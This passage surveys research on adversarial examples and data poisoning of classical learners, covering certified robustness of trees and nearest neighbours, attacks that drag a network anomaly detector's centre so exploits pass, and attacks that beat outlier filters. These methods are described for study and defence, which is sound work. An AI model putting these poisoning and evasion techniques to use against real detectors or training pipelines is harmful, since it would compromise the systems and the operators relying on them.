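| Diabetes | 0.05 | 24.7%, 54.5% | 27.3%, 31.8% | 22.7%, 55.2% | 27.3%, 35.7% |
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 1.7%, 99.9% | 3.0%, 9.2% | 0.4%, 89.6% | 0.7%, 3.8% |
| Sandals or sneakers | 0.1 | 2.4%, 100% | 5.7%, 10.8% | 1.7%, 99.8% | 3.6%, 8.0% |
| Speed limit 30 or 70 | 8/255 | 11.3%, 53.7% | 12.9%, 27.6% | 14.2%, 31.4% | 13.8%, 20.9% |

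For the robust trees on handwritten 2s and 6s, the fast certificate bounds the robust error at 4.1%, close to the exact 3.8%. For the ordinary trees, the bound is 100% and the exact error is 89.6%. The trees' thresholds help explain why robust training works. Most pixels in these images are fully black or fully white, and the robust trees almost always place their thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, so changing such a pixel by 0.3 cannot move it across them. Ordinary trees often place their thresholds close to 0 or 1.

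On all ten digits, with the same budget of 0.3, the robust trees had a certified robust error of 12.5%, while the best certified convolutional network in the comparison had 8.1%. On small colour photographs with a budget of 8/255, the trees misclassified 58% of the images even without an attacker.

These models are not proven to be optimal defences. For stumps, the worst-case loss is a convex function of a new stump's two output values, so the program can find the best stump to add by trying every feature and a limited list of thresholds. But it never revises the earlier stumps, so a different set might do better. For deeper trees, it also chooses the questions within each tree one at a time.

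### The nearest neighbour

A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, or 1-NN, gives an input the label of the closest training point. Suppose the training points are (0, 0) of class + and (4, 0) of class −, and the test point is (1, 0). The points equally far from both training points form a vertical line at 2, so the smallest l2 change that reaches the boundary is 1. With more features, the line becomes a plane. The distance from a test point z to the plane between its own side's training point p and an opposing point q is

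(‖z − q‖² − ‖z − p‖²) / (2‖q − p‖)

which here is (9 − 1)/(2 × 4) = 1.

If another training point of class + is added at (1, 1), moving the test point to (2, 0) no longer works, because (2, 0) is closer to the new point than to (4, 0). The attacker has to cross both bisecting lines, and the nearest place to do so is (2.2, −0.4), about 1.26 away. Moving straight towards (4, 0) would require a distance of 1.33. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, point out that earlier work had wrongly assumed that the optimal attack always follows such a straight line.

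The exact method for 1-NN solves one convex quadratic program for each opposing training point, with one constraint per bisecting plane. Its running time is polynomial in the amount of data, so the problem is tractable for 1-NN, unlike for tree ensembles. Any feasible solution to a program's dual gives a lower bound on the change the attacker needs. The simplest such bound is the smallest, over all opposing points, of the distance to the farthest bisecting plane. These distances also let the method skip opposing points that cannot beat the best attack found so far. On handwritten digits, it solved an average of only 2.53 of about 54,000 quadratic programs per test image.

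Over 100 correctly classified digits, the smallest l2 change that altered the 1-NN prediction averaged 1.491. The simple lower bound averaged 1.370, and an attack that moved straight towards a nearby point of another class needed 1.851, 24% more than the optimum. With an l∞ budget of 0.1, the exact robust error of 1-NN was 27.06%. Wang and colleagues contrast this with a convolutional network that an attack fooled on 81.68% of the images. However, the small network that Tjeng and colleagues certified on handwritten digits had a robust error of 4.38% with the same budget.

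### More neighbours, more cases

In many applications, the k nearest training points vote on the class. With k = 3, the attacker needs two opposing points among the three nearest, and the third may be any point of the original class. Each combination needs its own quadratic program. A training set of 1,000 points has 1,000 possible nearest neighbours, but about 166 million possible sets of three.

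Wang and colleagues therefore give only bounds for larger k. For k = 3, their lower bound first takes, for each opposing point, the second-largest distance to a bisecting plane, because the attacker may leave one plane uncrossed. It then takes the second-smallest of these values, because the attacker must bring two opposing points close. On handwritten 0s and 8s, the average smallest change that alters the prediction lay between 2.27 and 2.49 for one neighbour and between 2.18 and 3.79 for nine. These ranges overlap, so they do not show whether nine neighbours are more robust than one.

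Theory favours a large k where labels are noisy. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) proves that if k stays fixed while the data grow, robustness falls to zero wherever both labels can occur. With enough data, k points with the opposing label will lie close together near almost any input. The result is different when k grows at least in proportion to √(dn log n), for n training points with d features. For 10,000 points with 25 features, that expression is about 1,500, which is far too large for an exact attack that examines every combination.

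Yang and colleagues speed up their attack by searching only the regions that contain nearby training points from a different class. Searching 50 regions, it found smaller changes than the rival attacks on 3-NN for all nine data sets they tested. On random forests, it found the smallest changes for five data sets, and an attack that only queries the model did so for the other four. Neither attack comes with a proof of optimality, and the best attack on these forests remains unknown.

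### A defence from the best robust classifier

Yang and colleagues also describe the optimal defence for a known data distribution. If a classifier gives two inputs different labels, and no change smaller than r alters either label, the inputs must be at least 2r apart. Otherwise their midpoint would be less than r from both and would have to receive both labels. The optimal defence therefore chooses a region for each label, with the regions at least 2r apart, so that they contain as many correctly labelled inputs as possible. They prove that no classifier has a higher probability of being both correct and robust. In the example of two equally common Gaussian classes, the regions are two half-spaces separated by a gap of 2e.

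In practice, the developer has only a sample of the data. Adversarial pruning removes as few training points as possible so that the remaining points with different labels are at least 2r apart. The developer then trains an ordinary classifier on the remaining points. Suppose the points of class + are at 0, 0.8 and 2.2, those of class − are at 2, 3 and 4, and r is 0.5. Removing the point at 2.2 is enough. Before pruning, an input at 2 is 0.1 from the 1-NN boundary, and afterwards it is 0.6 away.

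With two classes, an efficient matching algorithm finds the smallest set of training points to prune, but with three or more the problem is NP-hard. After pruning, no change smaller than r to a remaining training point alters 1-NN's prediction. This guarantee does not extend to new inputs. Yang and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that the pruned classifier approximates the optimal one.

Under the exact attack, pruning increased the average change needed to fool 1-NN by factors of 1.19 to 4.69 across the nine data sets. Adversarial training made 1-NN easier to attack on eight of them. The averages cover only correctly classified inputs, so they leave out any accuracy lost through pruning.

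### Counting votes against poisoning

For poisoning, a larger k makes the proof easier. If an attacker replaces one training point, at most one vote moves from the winning label to another. Suppose 8 of 11 neighbours vote + and 3 vote −. After two replacements, + still wins by at least 6 to 5. Three can reverse the result, for example by relabelling three + neighbours, so the certificate of two replacements is exact for this input. Ignoring ties, a lead of g votes withstands ⌈g/2⌉ − 1 replacements, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, as Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) prove in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. With k = 1 the lead is a single vote, so the certificate covers no replacements.

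Certifying each input separately can be too pessimistic for a whole test set, because the attacker must use the same poisoned data against every input. Jia and colleagues improve the bound for radius nearest neighbours, in which every training point within a fixed distance votes. Suppose one test input is predicted + and another −, each by a lead of five votes. An attacker who can replace three training points can flip either prediction. The three new points reduce a lead by at most three, so the attacker must also remove at least two of the voters that supported the prediction. Those voters are + points for one input and − points for the other, so flipping both predictions would take at least four removals. The attacker has only three, so at least one prediction survives. This argument fails for k-NN, where a new point also pushes an old neighbour out of the k nearest.

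When the attacker could poison 1,000 training images of handwritten digits, this joint argument raised the certified accuracy of radius nearest neighbours by 15.1%. That made it 22.9% higher than for bagging, a defence in which many models trained on random subsets of the data vote. A poisoned image can corrupt several of those models, but only one vote among neighbours. Jia and colleagues used k = 5,000 in their k-NN experiments. They found that letting more neighbours vote (a larger k) lowers accuracy when there is no attack, but slows its decline as poisoning increases.

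Vote counting does not work for a decision tree, because one training point can change the first question and everything below it. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, consider an attacker who may have inserted up to n training points, and ask whether removing any n or fewer points could change a given prediction. With 1,000 training points and n = 10, there are about 10²³ possible sets of points to remove. Their tool, Antidote, uses abstract interpretation, a software verification technique that runs a program on a compact description of many inputs at once.

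In their small example, 13 numbers are black or white, and the tree's only test is whether a number is at most 10. Nine numbers pass, and seven of those are white, so the tree labels the number 5 white. Whichever two numbers the program removes, this test remains one of the best and the share of white numbers on that side stays between 5/7 and 1, so the label cannot change. The program tracks the two ends of this range instead of training 92 trees, and it follows only the path that the number 5 takes.

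For one image of a handwritten 7, Antidote proved in 90 seconds that up to 192 poisoned points could not have changed the label. The proof covers about 10⁴³² possible training sets. The method is sound but incomplete, meaning it can fail to certify a prediction that is in fact robust, because its ranges can combine extremes that no single training set produces.

### When the boundary curves

Replacing the linear function in a classifier with even a low-degree polynomial can make an optimal attack hard to find. A polynomial classifier assigns a class according to whether a polynomial in the features exceeds a threshold. Degree one gives the linear classifier, and degree two adds squares and products of pairs of features.

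In this example, the features are dots with lines between some pairs, and the score is the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over the joined pairs. The input is all zeros, and the attacker may change every feature by up to e. Each term is convex, so some optimal attack moves every feature to e or −e. With 100 features, there are about 10³⁰ combinations of signs. A line adds 4e² to the score if its ends have opposite signs and nothing otherwise. Maximising the score therefore means dividing the dots into two groups with as many lines as possible between them, which is the maximum cut problem and is NP-hard.

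Under an l2 budget, the same score is easy to maximise, because its maximum is e² times the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes the lines. For three dots all joined to each other and e = 1, the maximum is 3 under l2 and 8 under l∞.

Therefore, no efficient attack can be exact under l∞ for every degree-two classifier, unless all NP-hard problems of this kind have fast solutions. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) instead uses convex relaxations to construct polynomial-time attacks with provable guarantees for degrees one and two, then trains robust classifiers with those attacks.

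## Can the best way to poison a simple learner be proved?

A nearest-neighbour prediction can be certified by counting votes, because replacing one training point changes at most one vote. For a learner that averages its data, a formula gives the effect of each new point. Kloft and Laskov used this formula to prove which points an attacker should add and how far they can shift the model.

### A detector that learns from what it accepts

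Kloft and Laskov's network monitor treats each piece of traffic as a point. It flags any new point more than a distance r from c, the mean of the traffic it has accepted. Engineers have also used such detectors on vibration data from jet engines. Normal traffic changes over time, so the detector updates c after each point it accepts, but not after those it flags. It starts from clean data, and the operator sets r by hand. They point out that a detector that also learned r would give the attacker something else to poison.

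The attacker has an exploit, a piece of malicious traffic that the detector currently flags. He can send new traffic but can't alter or delete what the detector has already stored. So he sends points that the detector will accept and that drag the centre towards the exploit, until the exploit is within r of the centre. If the exploit starts 4r from the centre, the centre has to move 3r.

### The best point to send

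Suppose for now that all new traffic comes from the attacker. The detector gives its stored data a fixed weight of n points, and each time it accepts a new point, it removes one point's worth of weight at the current mean. Kloft and Laskov call this rule average-out. Accepting a new point x moves the centre c by (x − c)/n.

The detector accepts x only if x is within r of c, so the centre moves by at most r/n. Only movement towards the exploit helps the attacker, so the best point is at distance r from c on the line towards the exploit. It moves the centre the full r/n in that direction. A point at the same distance but 60 degrees off the line would achieve half as much, and the detector would reject any point further out.

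Each point can move the centre by at most r/n, wherever the centre is. Therefore i points can move it by at most i·r/n, and an attacker who always sends the best single point reaches this limit. This greedy attack is optimal because no step reduces what later steps can achieve. Greedy attacks are not always optimal, as the example of the falsified records showed.

### How many points the attacker needs

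If the detector keeps all its data instead, the best point to send is the same but each one counts for less. The i-th point moves the centre by r/(n + i), so the total movement after i points is

r·(1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)) ≤ r·ln(1 + i/n)

To move the centre by D radii, the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, compared with nD under average-out. For n = 1,000:

| Movement of the centre | Points needed with average-out | Points needed if the detector keeps all data |
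|---|---|---|
| 0.1r | 100 | about 105 |
| r | 1,000 | about 1,720 |
| 2r | 2,000 | about 6,390 |
| 3r | 3,000 | about 19,100 |

In *Bounding an Attack's Complexity for a Simple Learning Model* (2006), Nelson and Joseph had already found the exponential growth shown in the last column. But a detector that keeps all its data hardly responds to legitimate changes in traffic either, which defeats the purpose of updating it. A larger fixed window has a milder version of this problem. With n = 10,000, the attacker needs ten times as many points, but the detector also takes ten times as long to adapt.

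Kloft and Laskov examined three other rules for discarding data. On average, removing a random stored point gives the same result as average-out. Removing the oldest point is no safer, and at first it helps the attacker. The oldest points are clean ones behind the moving centre, so removing them pushes the centre further forward. After 1,000 attack points, the centre would have moved about 1.7r instead of r.

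Replacing the stored point nearest to the new one looks safer because it preserves variety in the stored data. Suppose the stored points are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, r is 1 and the exploit is far to the right. The attacker does best by sending 1, which replaces 0.5 and moves the centre by 0.5/3, or about 0.17. Under average-out, the attacker could have moved it by 0.33.

With many features, the attacker finds the best replacement for each stored point by solving a small optimisation problem, then picks the best of those. This gives the optimal next step but not necessarily the optimal sequence of steps. A stored point can fall so far behind that it is no longer the nearest one to any new point the learner would accept. It then stays in the data permanently and holds the centre back. Kloft and Laskov's attacker therefore sometimes skips the best next step and instead replaces a point that is about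 to become unreachable.

They simulated this attack on 100 stored points with between 2 and 100 features. The centre moved at a steady rate, which was higher with more features. With many features, it moved faster than under average-out. The attack has not been proved optimal over many steps, but it shows that the rule does not protect the detector.

### A ceiling that no amount of patience overcomes

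Real detectors also receive clean traffic, which pulls the centre back. Suppose a share v of new points comes from the attacker and the rest are clean points that average out at the original centre. Under average-out, an attack point moves the centre forward by at most 1/n of a radius. If the centre has already moved D radii, a clean point moves it back by D/n on average. The expected movement per point is therefore

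v/n − (1 − v)·D/n

This is zero when D = v/(1 − v), so on average the centre moves no further than that, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move it by at most 0.053 radii on average, and one with 15% by at most 0.176. The window size n affects only how quickly the centre approaches this limit.

Kloft and Laskov's theorem gives the same ceiling and adds the exact expected movement after i points:

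(1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)^i) · v/(1 − v)

The attack that always sends the best single point achieves this, so it is optimal here too. The centre could move further by chance in a particular run, but the variance provably shrinks to zero as the window and the number of points grow.

This result assumes that the detector accepts every clean point even after the centre has moved. In reality, as the centre moves, the detector rejects clean points on the far side, which then no longer pull the centre back. Once the centre has moved more than 2r, the detector rejects all clean traffic, so none of it counteracts the attack.

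Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor false alarms. If the share of clean points that the detector flags exceeds a limit α, the operator restores an earlier safe centre and switches off updating. For clean traffic that is spread symmetrically around the original centre, they prove that the expected movement in radii is at most

(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

If the attacker controls 15% of the traffic and the false-alarm limit is 0.5%, the ceiling rises only from 0.176 to 0.182. Unlike the previous result, this is an upper bound that attacks may be unable to reach. An attacker who triggers the alarm loses all progress, so may do better by pushing less hard. The bound still applies, because no accepted point can push the centre further than a point at distance r.

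### Attacks on real web traffic

To test the theory, Kloft and Laskov recorded 2,950 ordinary web requests and generated 20 types of exploit with Metasploit, a toolkit for security testing. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contains. The best attack point in theory may not correspond to any real request, and finding the real request closest to it is NP-hard. They therefore joined pieces of ordinary requests and suggested hiding the result in a part of the request that web servers should ignore.

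An attacker who controlled all new traffic succeeded easily. One detector started with 250 training points and replaced the nearest neighbour of each point it added. The attacker got every exploit past it after sending at most 35% as many points as the detector started with. The detector's centre moved about half as fast as the theory predicts for average-out, and Kloft and Laskov attribute the slower movement to the approximations needed to build real requests.

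The exploits were typically between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the accepted region. If v is the attacker's share of the traffic, setting v/(1 − v) equal to these distances gives a required share of between 5.5% and 15.2%. In a simulated attack on an average-out detector, one of the most distant exploits, with a predicted share of 15.2%, was rejected when the attacker controlled 14% of the traffic and accepted at 16%.

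The experiment supports the formula, although it covers only one exploit in detail. The protection the ceiling provides depends on the site. Supplying 15% of the traffic to a busy website would be expensive, but on a quiet one it might take a single computer. The false-alarm limit also requires a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest collecting new traffic, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate, and only then letting the detector learn from it.

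### A ceiling and an attack from the same calculation

When a developer trains a classifier by minimising a loss, no formula as simple as (x − c)/n gives the effect of a new point. This is why Steinhardt and colleagues fix the model before the attacker chooses any points. Suppose the attacker can add p poisoned points for every clean one, and a filter removes outliers before training. The ceiling that a model w gives on the training loss, counted per clean point, is then

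U(w) = average loss of w on the clean data + p × highest loss of w on any point that passes the filter

In the earlier example, the 100 clean numbers are all 0.40. Here the attacker appends five numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner reports the mean of all 105 because the mean minimises the squared error. For w = 0.40, the clean loss is zero and the most damaging number is 1, with a loss of 0.36, so the ceiling is 0.05 × 0.36 = 0.018. For w = 0.429, the ceiling is 0.0171, made up of 0.0008 for the clean numbers and 0.0163 for the added ones. Appending five ones makes the learner report 45/105, or 0.429, with a training loss of 0.0171. This equals the ceiling for w = 0.429, so no attack can cause a higher training loss.

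The difference between the lowest ceiling and the loss that an actual attack causes is the duality gap. Steinhardt and colleagues compute both sides of it with an online algorithm, which improves the model a little after each new point:

1. Find the point with the highest loss under the current model, among those that pass the filter.
2. Compute U(w) for the current model and keep the lowest value found so far as the certificate.
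3. Add the point to the attack.
4. Adjust the model slightly to reduce its loss on the clean data and on the new point.
5. Repeat until the attacker's budget runs out.

Changing the model between rounds lets the attack include different kinds of points. Suppose the clean numbers are all 0.5 and the attacker can add six more. Six ones would cause a loss of 0.0142, but the lowest ceiling is 0.015. The algorithm starts near 0.5 and first picks, say, a one. It then moves the model up slightly, which makes zero the most damaging number, so it picks a zero and moves the model down. It ends with three ones and three zeros, which cause a loss of exactly 0.015.

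The proof that the gap shrinks uses regret, a standard measure in online learning. Regret is the total loss of the changing models minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. If the loss is convex, the duality gap is at most the regret divided by the number of rounds. The regret of Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm grows at most with the square root of the number of rounds, so the upper limit on the gap halves when the number of poisoned points quadruples.

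### From training loss to test error

Even when the gap is zero, the certificate holds for new data only if test and training loss are close and the filter removes little useful clean data. Limiting the size of the weights helps keep the two losses close, because their difference is then at most roughly proportional to the weight limit divided by the square root of the number of examples.

The certificate also includes the loss on the poisoned points. Losses are never negative, so it is still an upper bound, but it can be very loose. With the numbers at 0.40, the certificate gives a bound of 0.0171, which is 21 times the loss of 0.0008 on the clean numbers after the optimal attack. The bound is tight when the model fits the poisoned points well, because they then add little to it.

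### When the filter knows the clean data

Steinhardt and colleagues trained linear support vector machines after applying two filters to the data. The sphere filter removes points that are too far from the mean of their class. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two class means. For a fixed model, finding the most damaging point that passes both filters is a convex problem, so a solver can do it quickly. They first gave the filters the true class means, which no real defender would know. If a defence fails even with this information, a practical version is very unlikely to succeed.

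The oracle filters worked well on two image data sets. MNIST-1-7 contains 13,007 training images of handwritten ones and sevens. Dogfish contains 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 numbers from a pretrained neural network. Even when the attacker added 30 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, the test error stayed at or below 4% for every attack tested. The certified limits were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish.

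The attack nearly reached the ceiling on training loss for both data sets, so a poor search does not explain the difference between 4% and the certified limits. Part of the difference comes from how a support vector machine measures loss. A misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so a ceiling on the average loss is also a ceiling on the share of errors. But correctly classified examples close to the boundary also add to the loss, so the share of errors can be lower than the average loss.

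Steinhardt and colleagues also tried copying clean points and giving the copies the wrong label, and moving poisoned points step by step in the direction that increases the test loss. Both attacks did considerably less damage than the one from their algorithm, so testing the defence against only these two would have made it look better than it is.

Text was much easier to attack. The IMDB dataset contains 25,000 film reviews, each represented by which of 89,527 words it contains. Even with the oracle filters in place, the attacker raised the test error from 12% to 23% by adding 750 poisoned reviews, equal to 3% of the dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of irrelevant words, which give the attacker many ways to change a review without moving it too far from its class mean.

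The certificate was also much looser for text. Word counts must be whole numbers, so finding the worst review is an integer program. The upper bound drops this requirement, but a real attack has to meet it. For IMDB, the solver could not find even an approximate solution, so Steinhardt and colleagues randomly rounded fractional word counts instead. They therefore know that poisoning can raise the error to at least 23%, but not how much further the best attack could raise it.

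### When the poison moves the filter

In practice, a defender has to estimate the class means from data that may already contain poison. Suppose the 100 clean points of a class have a mean of 0, and the filter keeps points within 2 of the estimated mean. If the attacker adds 30 points at 2.6, the estimated mean moves to 0.6. The poisoned points are then exactly 2 from the estimated mean and pass the filter, although a filter centred on the true mean would have removed them. With only 3 points, the attacker could place them no further out than 2.06.

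The slab filter is more vulnerable, because moving a class mean also turns the line along which the filter measures distance. On MNIST-1-7, the attacker put nearly all the poison in one place, which turned the slab so far that the poison could lie well beyond the other class. With 30% poison, test error rose from 1% to 40%. On Dogfish, it rose from 1% to 22%. The certified limits of 7% and 10% hold only for filters that the attacker cannot influence.

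The proof that the duality gap shrinks also fails when the filter depends on the poison. With a fixed filter, the algorithm can combine points from different rounds into one attack. Otherwise, two sets of points that each pass the filter alone may fail together, because combining them changes the class means.

Steinhardt and colleagues can still compute bounds for two-class support vector machines. They show that for a fixed model, the worst poison needs at most four distinct points. Once the share of poison at each point is set, a solver finds the most damaging positions by optimizing a 7 × 7 matrix. They then try many random splits of the poison and keep the worst result. With up to 5% poison, this gave a maximum training loss of 0.12 on MNIST-1-7, which they regard as safe. But random sampling can miss the worst split, so this bound could be too low.

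### Later attacks on outlier filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang asked whether an attacker with a small budget could beat realistic filters, all fitted to the poisoned data. They tested five filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of every class:

- One filter removed points far from their class mean.
- The slab filter measured that distance only along the line between the class means.
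- Another trained a model on all the data and removed the points it fitted worst.
- Another looked for points outside the main directions in which the data vary.
- The last removed points that were far from their five nearest neighbours.

The attacker did not need to know which filter the defender would use, and Koh and colleagues judged each attack by its result against the filter that resisted it best. With 3% poison, they reached the following errors:

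| Data set | Test error without poison | Test error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam) | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |

The attacks work partly because the poisoned points lie close together, so a filter that removes isolated points will miss them. Koh and colleagues also prove that concentrating the poison doesn't weaken it. For support vector machines and logistic regression with a fixed filter, two distinct points, one for each class, can produce any model that a larger variety could. The proof requires that, for each class, the set of points that pass the filter is convex.

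The reason is easiest to see for a support vector machine. The combined effect on the weights of all poisoned points of one class that have a positive loss depends only on their number and average position. The attacker can therefore move them all to that average, which also passes the filter because the permitted set is convex. A defender could remove exact duplicates, but the attacker could make the points distinct again by adding a little random noise.

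One of the attacks decides where to put the points by starting with a decoy, a model that has a high test error but still fits the clean data fairly well. The attacker then looks for points that make training produce the decoy. For a convex loss, this happens if the clean data and the poisoned points pull the decoy's weights equally in opposite directions. For a support vector machine and a fixed split of the poisoned points between the classes, finding the points is a convex problem. On the spam data, this attack took 27 seconds to reach an error of 17%. A more direct attack, which repeatedly estimated how moving each point would change the trained model, took 286 minutes.

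Each search for points is convex, but the attack as a whole is heuristic. Koh and colleagues built 99 decoys for the spam data by adding relabelled test examples to the training set, and kept the 48 most promising. A better decoy might exist outside this list. Proving that no better choice exists requires an exact search, which is feasible only for some small problems.

### Do the later attacks contradict the certificate?

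The MNIST-1-7 results are consistent with the certificate, since Steinhardt and colleagues had found that small amounts of poison could do little there. For text, the certificate guaranteed little protection. The 29% error on IMDB is higher than the 23% from the earlier attack with the same amount of poison, but the two experiments used different filters, so better attacks may not explain the whole difference.

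With 30% poison on MNIST-1-7, the order was reversed. Koh and colleagues' more direct attack raised the error by 1.1 percentage points when the attacker ignored the poison's effect on the filter, and by 7.5 points when the attacker accounted for it. The specialised attack by Steinhardt and colleagues had raised it by 39 points. A developer who tested this defence only with the newer attack would have missed most of the possible increase in error. Koh and colleagues suggest that poor settings may partly explain the result, but they did not investigate further because they considered such large poisoning budgets unrealistic.

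The newer work also complicates the assumption that test and training loss stay close. Penalising large weights is the usual way to keep them close, and it also limits how far any single point can change the model. But Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty can make the model easier to poison. The model then fits the few poisoned points less well, so minimising the training loss keeps moving the model towards them.

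Neither paper tests an attack aimed directly at the assumption that the filter removes little of value from the clean data. An attacker might place poison so that the filter discards the clean examples that matter most. Koh and colleagues leave this possibility out and acknowledge that doing so favours the defender.

Even where the certificate's assumptions hold, a defender who suspects poisoning cannot compute it because they do not have the clean data it requires. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend running it on known clean data sets to compare defences before deployment. A developer can then rule out defences that fail on those data sets, but has no guarantee for the data the deployed system will receive.

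## How far can a computer search for the worst possible poisoning?

Poisoning a trained model is a two-level problem. At the inner level, the learner picks the model w* that best fits the clean and poisoned data together. At the outer level, the attacker picks the poisoned data so that w* does as much damage as possible:

maximise damage(w*) over the permitted poison, where w* minimises the training loss on clean data and poison

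An attacker who tries out different poisons has to retrain the model for each one. Kloft and Laskov avoided this retraining by using a formula for the mean, and Steinhardt and colleagues avoided it by fixing the model first. Other attacks require a computer to search for the worst poisoning.

### Regression with a few poisoned points

Linear regression is one case where a formula still works. Suppose the clean data are (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5), and the model predicts y as a slope times x. The best slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is 50/50 = 1. An attacker may add one point (x, y) up to 10 from the origin and wants the slope to be as low as possible. The new slope is

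(50 + xy) / (50 + x²)

Because x² + y² is at most 100, xy cannot be less than −50, so the slope cannot fall below 0. Adding the point (7.07, −7.07) brings the slope to 0, so that point is optimal. Anyone who reads the slope as a measure of importance would now conclude that x has no effect on y.

*Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) solves this problem for any number of features. The change in the chosen coefficient is a non-convex ratio of two quadratic functions of the new point. The paper rewrites the problem as one with a single quadratic constraint, for which the upper and lower bounds are known to meet. The best point then follows from an eigenvector of a matrix built from the clean data. In the example, the formula gives 4/3 as the highest slope the attacker can cause.

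The closed form no longer works if the attacker also wants to leave the other coefficients almost unchanged. Li and colleagues then need a series of increasingly tight convex relaxations, although a short series was enough to find the global optimum in their examples. For an attacker who can add a rank-one matrix to the whole table of features, which is one pattern of changes scaled differently for each example, they prove only that their method reaches a critical point, where no small change gives an immediate improvement.

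Finding the most damaging set of several points to add is also harder than finding the most damaging single point. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) studies databases that use a regression line to predict each key's position in a sorted list. An attacker inserts keys to make the predictions worse, which slows down searches. The paper proves that the most damaging single key is always right next to an existing one, so the attacker has at most two candidates to try per existing key.

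Earlier work had assumed that repeating this step was optimal for inserting several keys. For the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, this greedy attack inserts 12 and then 10, which raises the mean squared error from 0.13 to 0.56. The best pair is 37 and 38, which raises it to 0.60. The greedy attack misses this pair because inserting 12 first raises the error more than inserting 37 first, by less than 0.001.

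Sato and colleagues also compute an upper bound on the error. In 3,000 small cases where they could find the optimal error, the greedy attack always achieved at least 93% of it, and the upper bound was never more than 9.2% above the optimum.

### Where gradient search stops

Most learners have no formula for w*. But if the training loss is smooth and convex, w* is any model at which the gradient of the total loss is zero:

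gradient on the clean data + gradient on the poison = 0

When the loss has kinks or training has constraints, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions play the same role. Replacing the inner minimisation with these conditions turns the two-level problem into a single-level one. The attacker can also use the conditions to calculate how w* changes when a poisoned point moves slightly, and then move the point in the direction that increases the damage fastest.

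This does not usually make the outer problem convex, because the conditions multiply the model's weights by the poisoned features. For example, suppose the clean data are the same three points, but the attacker now adds a point (x, 5) with x between −10 and 10, and wants the largest error on the clean points. A search that always moves uphill gives different answers depending on where it starts:

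| Starting x | Final x | Slope of the model | Mean squared error on the clean points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.11 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.67 | 1.85 |
| −1 | −10 | 0 | 16.7 |

All three final points are local optima, where no small move increases the damage, but the first does only about one eightieth of the damage of the last. With a single number to choose, the attacker could check the whole range, but this is impossible for an image with hundreds of pixels.

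*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) uses this kind of search. Training points well on the correct side of a support vector machine's boundary have no effect on it. The rest lie exactly on the margin or violate it. As long as no point moves from one of these groups to another, the optimality conditions give the rate at which the weights change as the poisoned point moves. The attack copies a clean point and flips its label, then repeatedly moves it a small step and retrains the model until a step barely raises the validation loss.

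In the runs Biggio and colleagues show, with 100 training images of two handwritten digits, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. For artificial data with two features, they also retrained the model with the poisoned point at each position on a grid in turn, so they could compare the search's result with the error at every position. For a curved boundary, the search happened to find the position with the highest error, but they claim only that it reliably finds good local maxima.

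Mei and Zhu (2015) used the optimality conditions to steer a learner towards a chosen model. According to *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020), that attack still relies on local gradient search and can get stuck in bad local optima. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) developed an optimisation framework for poisoning linear regression. They also proved an upper limit on the effect of poisoning, which holds only when the developer uses their defence.

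### A cheap rival to the search

In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) ask whether attacks on linear classifiers need the two-level problem. Their heuristic finds where one class's examples are densest and inserts points there labelled as another class. It needs a sample of similar data but not the training set, and it never retrains the model. It builds each poisoned image as a weighted sum of existing ones, so for handwritten digits it chooses about 15 weights instead of 784 pixel values.

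The heuristic damaged support vector machines and logistic regression about as much as the gradient attacks did, and sometimes more when regularisation was weak. For a support vector machine that distinguishes 4s from 0s, it produced 100 poisoned images in 11 seconds, compared with 123 seconds for the attack by Biggio and colleagues. For logistic regression on photographs of frogs and ships, it took 9 seconds to produce 75 images, while the gradient attack took 4.7 hours.

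The heuristic beat the gradient search, which suggests that even a search that takes a lot of computation can miss better attacks. However, the search maximises the loss on validation data, while Cinà and colleagues report accuracy on test data, so the heuristic could have done better even if the search had found its true optimum. Neither method gives an upper bound on the damage, so the worst case remains unknown.

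### How many points does a chosen model take?

Some attackers start with a target model that has the errors they want, as in the decoy attack by Koh and colleagues. Suya and colleagues give a method for reaching such a target:

1. Train a model on the clean data and the poison added so far.
2. Find the point where this model's loss exceeds the target's loss by the most.
3. Add that point to the poison and repeat.

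For a convex loss with suitable regularisation, the trained model provably converges to any target model that some training data could produce. After T poisoned points, the largest difference in loss between the two models is at most proportional to log(T)/T. The attack converges faster if the target already fits the clean data fairly well.

They also prove that an attacker needs a minimum number of poisoned points to make the learner choose the target model. The learner will choose the target only if no other model has a lower total loss. If a rival model fits the clean data better than the target does, each poisoned point can reduce the rival's advantage by only a limited amount. Dividing the advantage by the most that one point can reduce it gives a minimum number of points.

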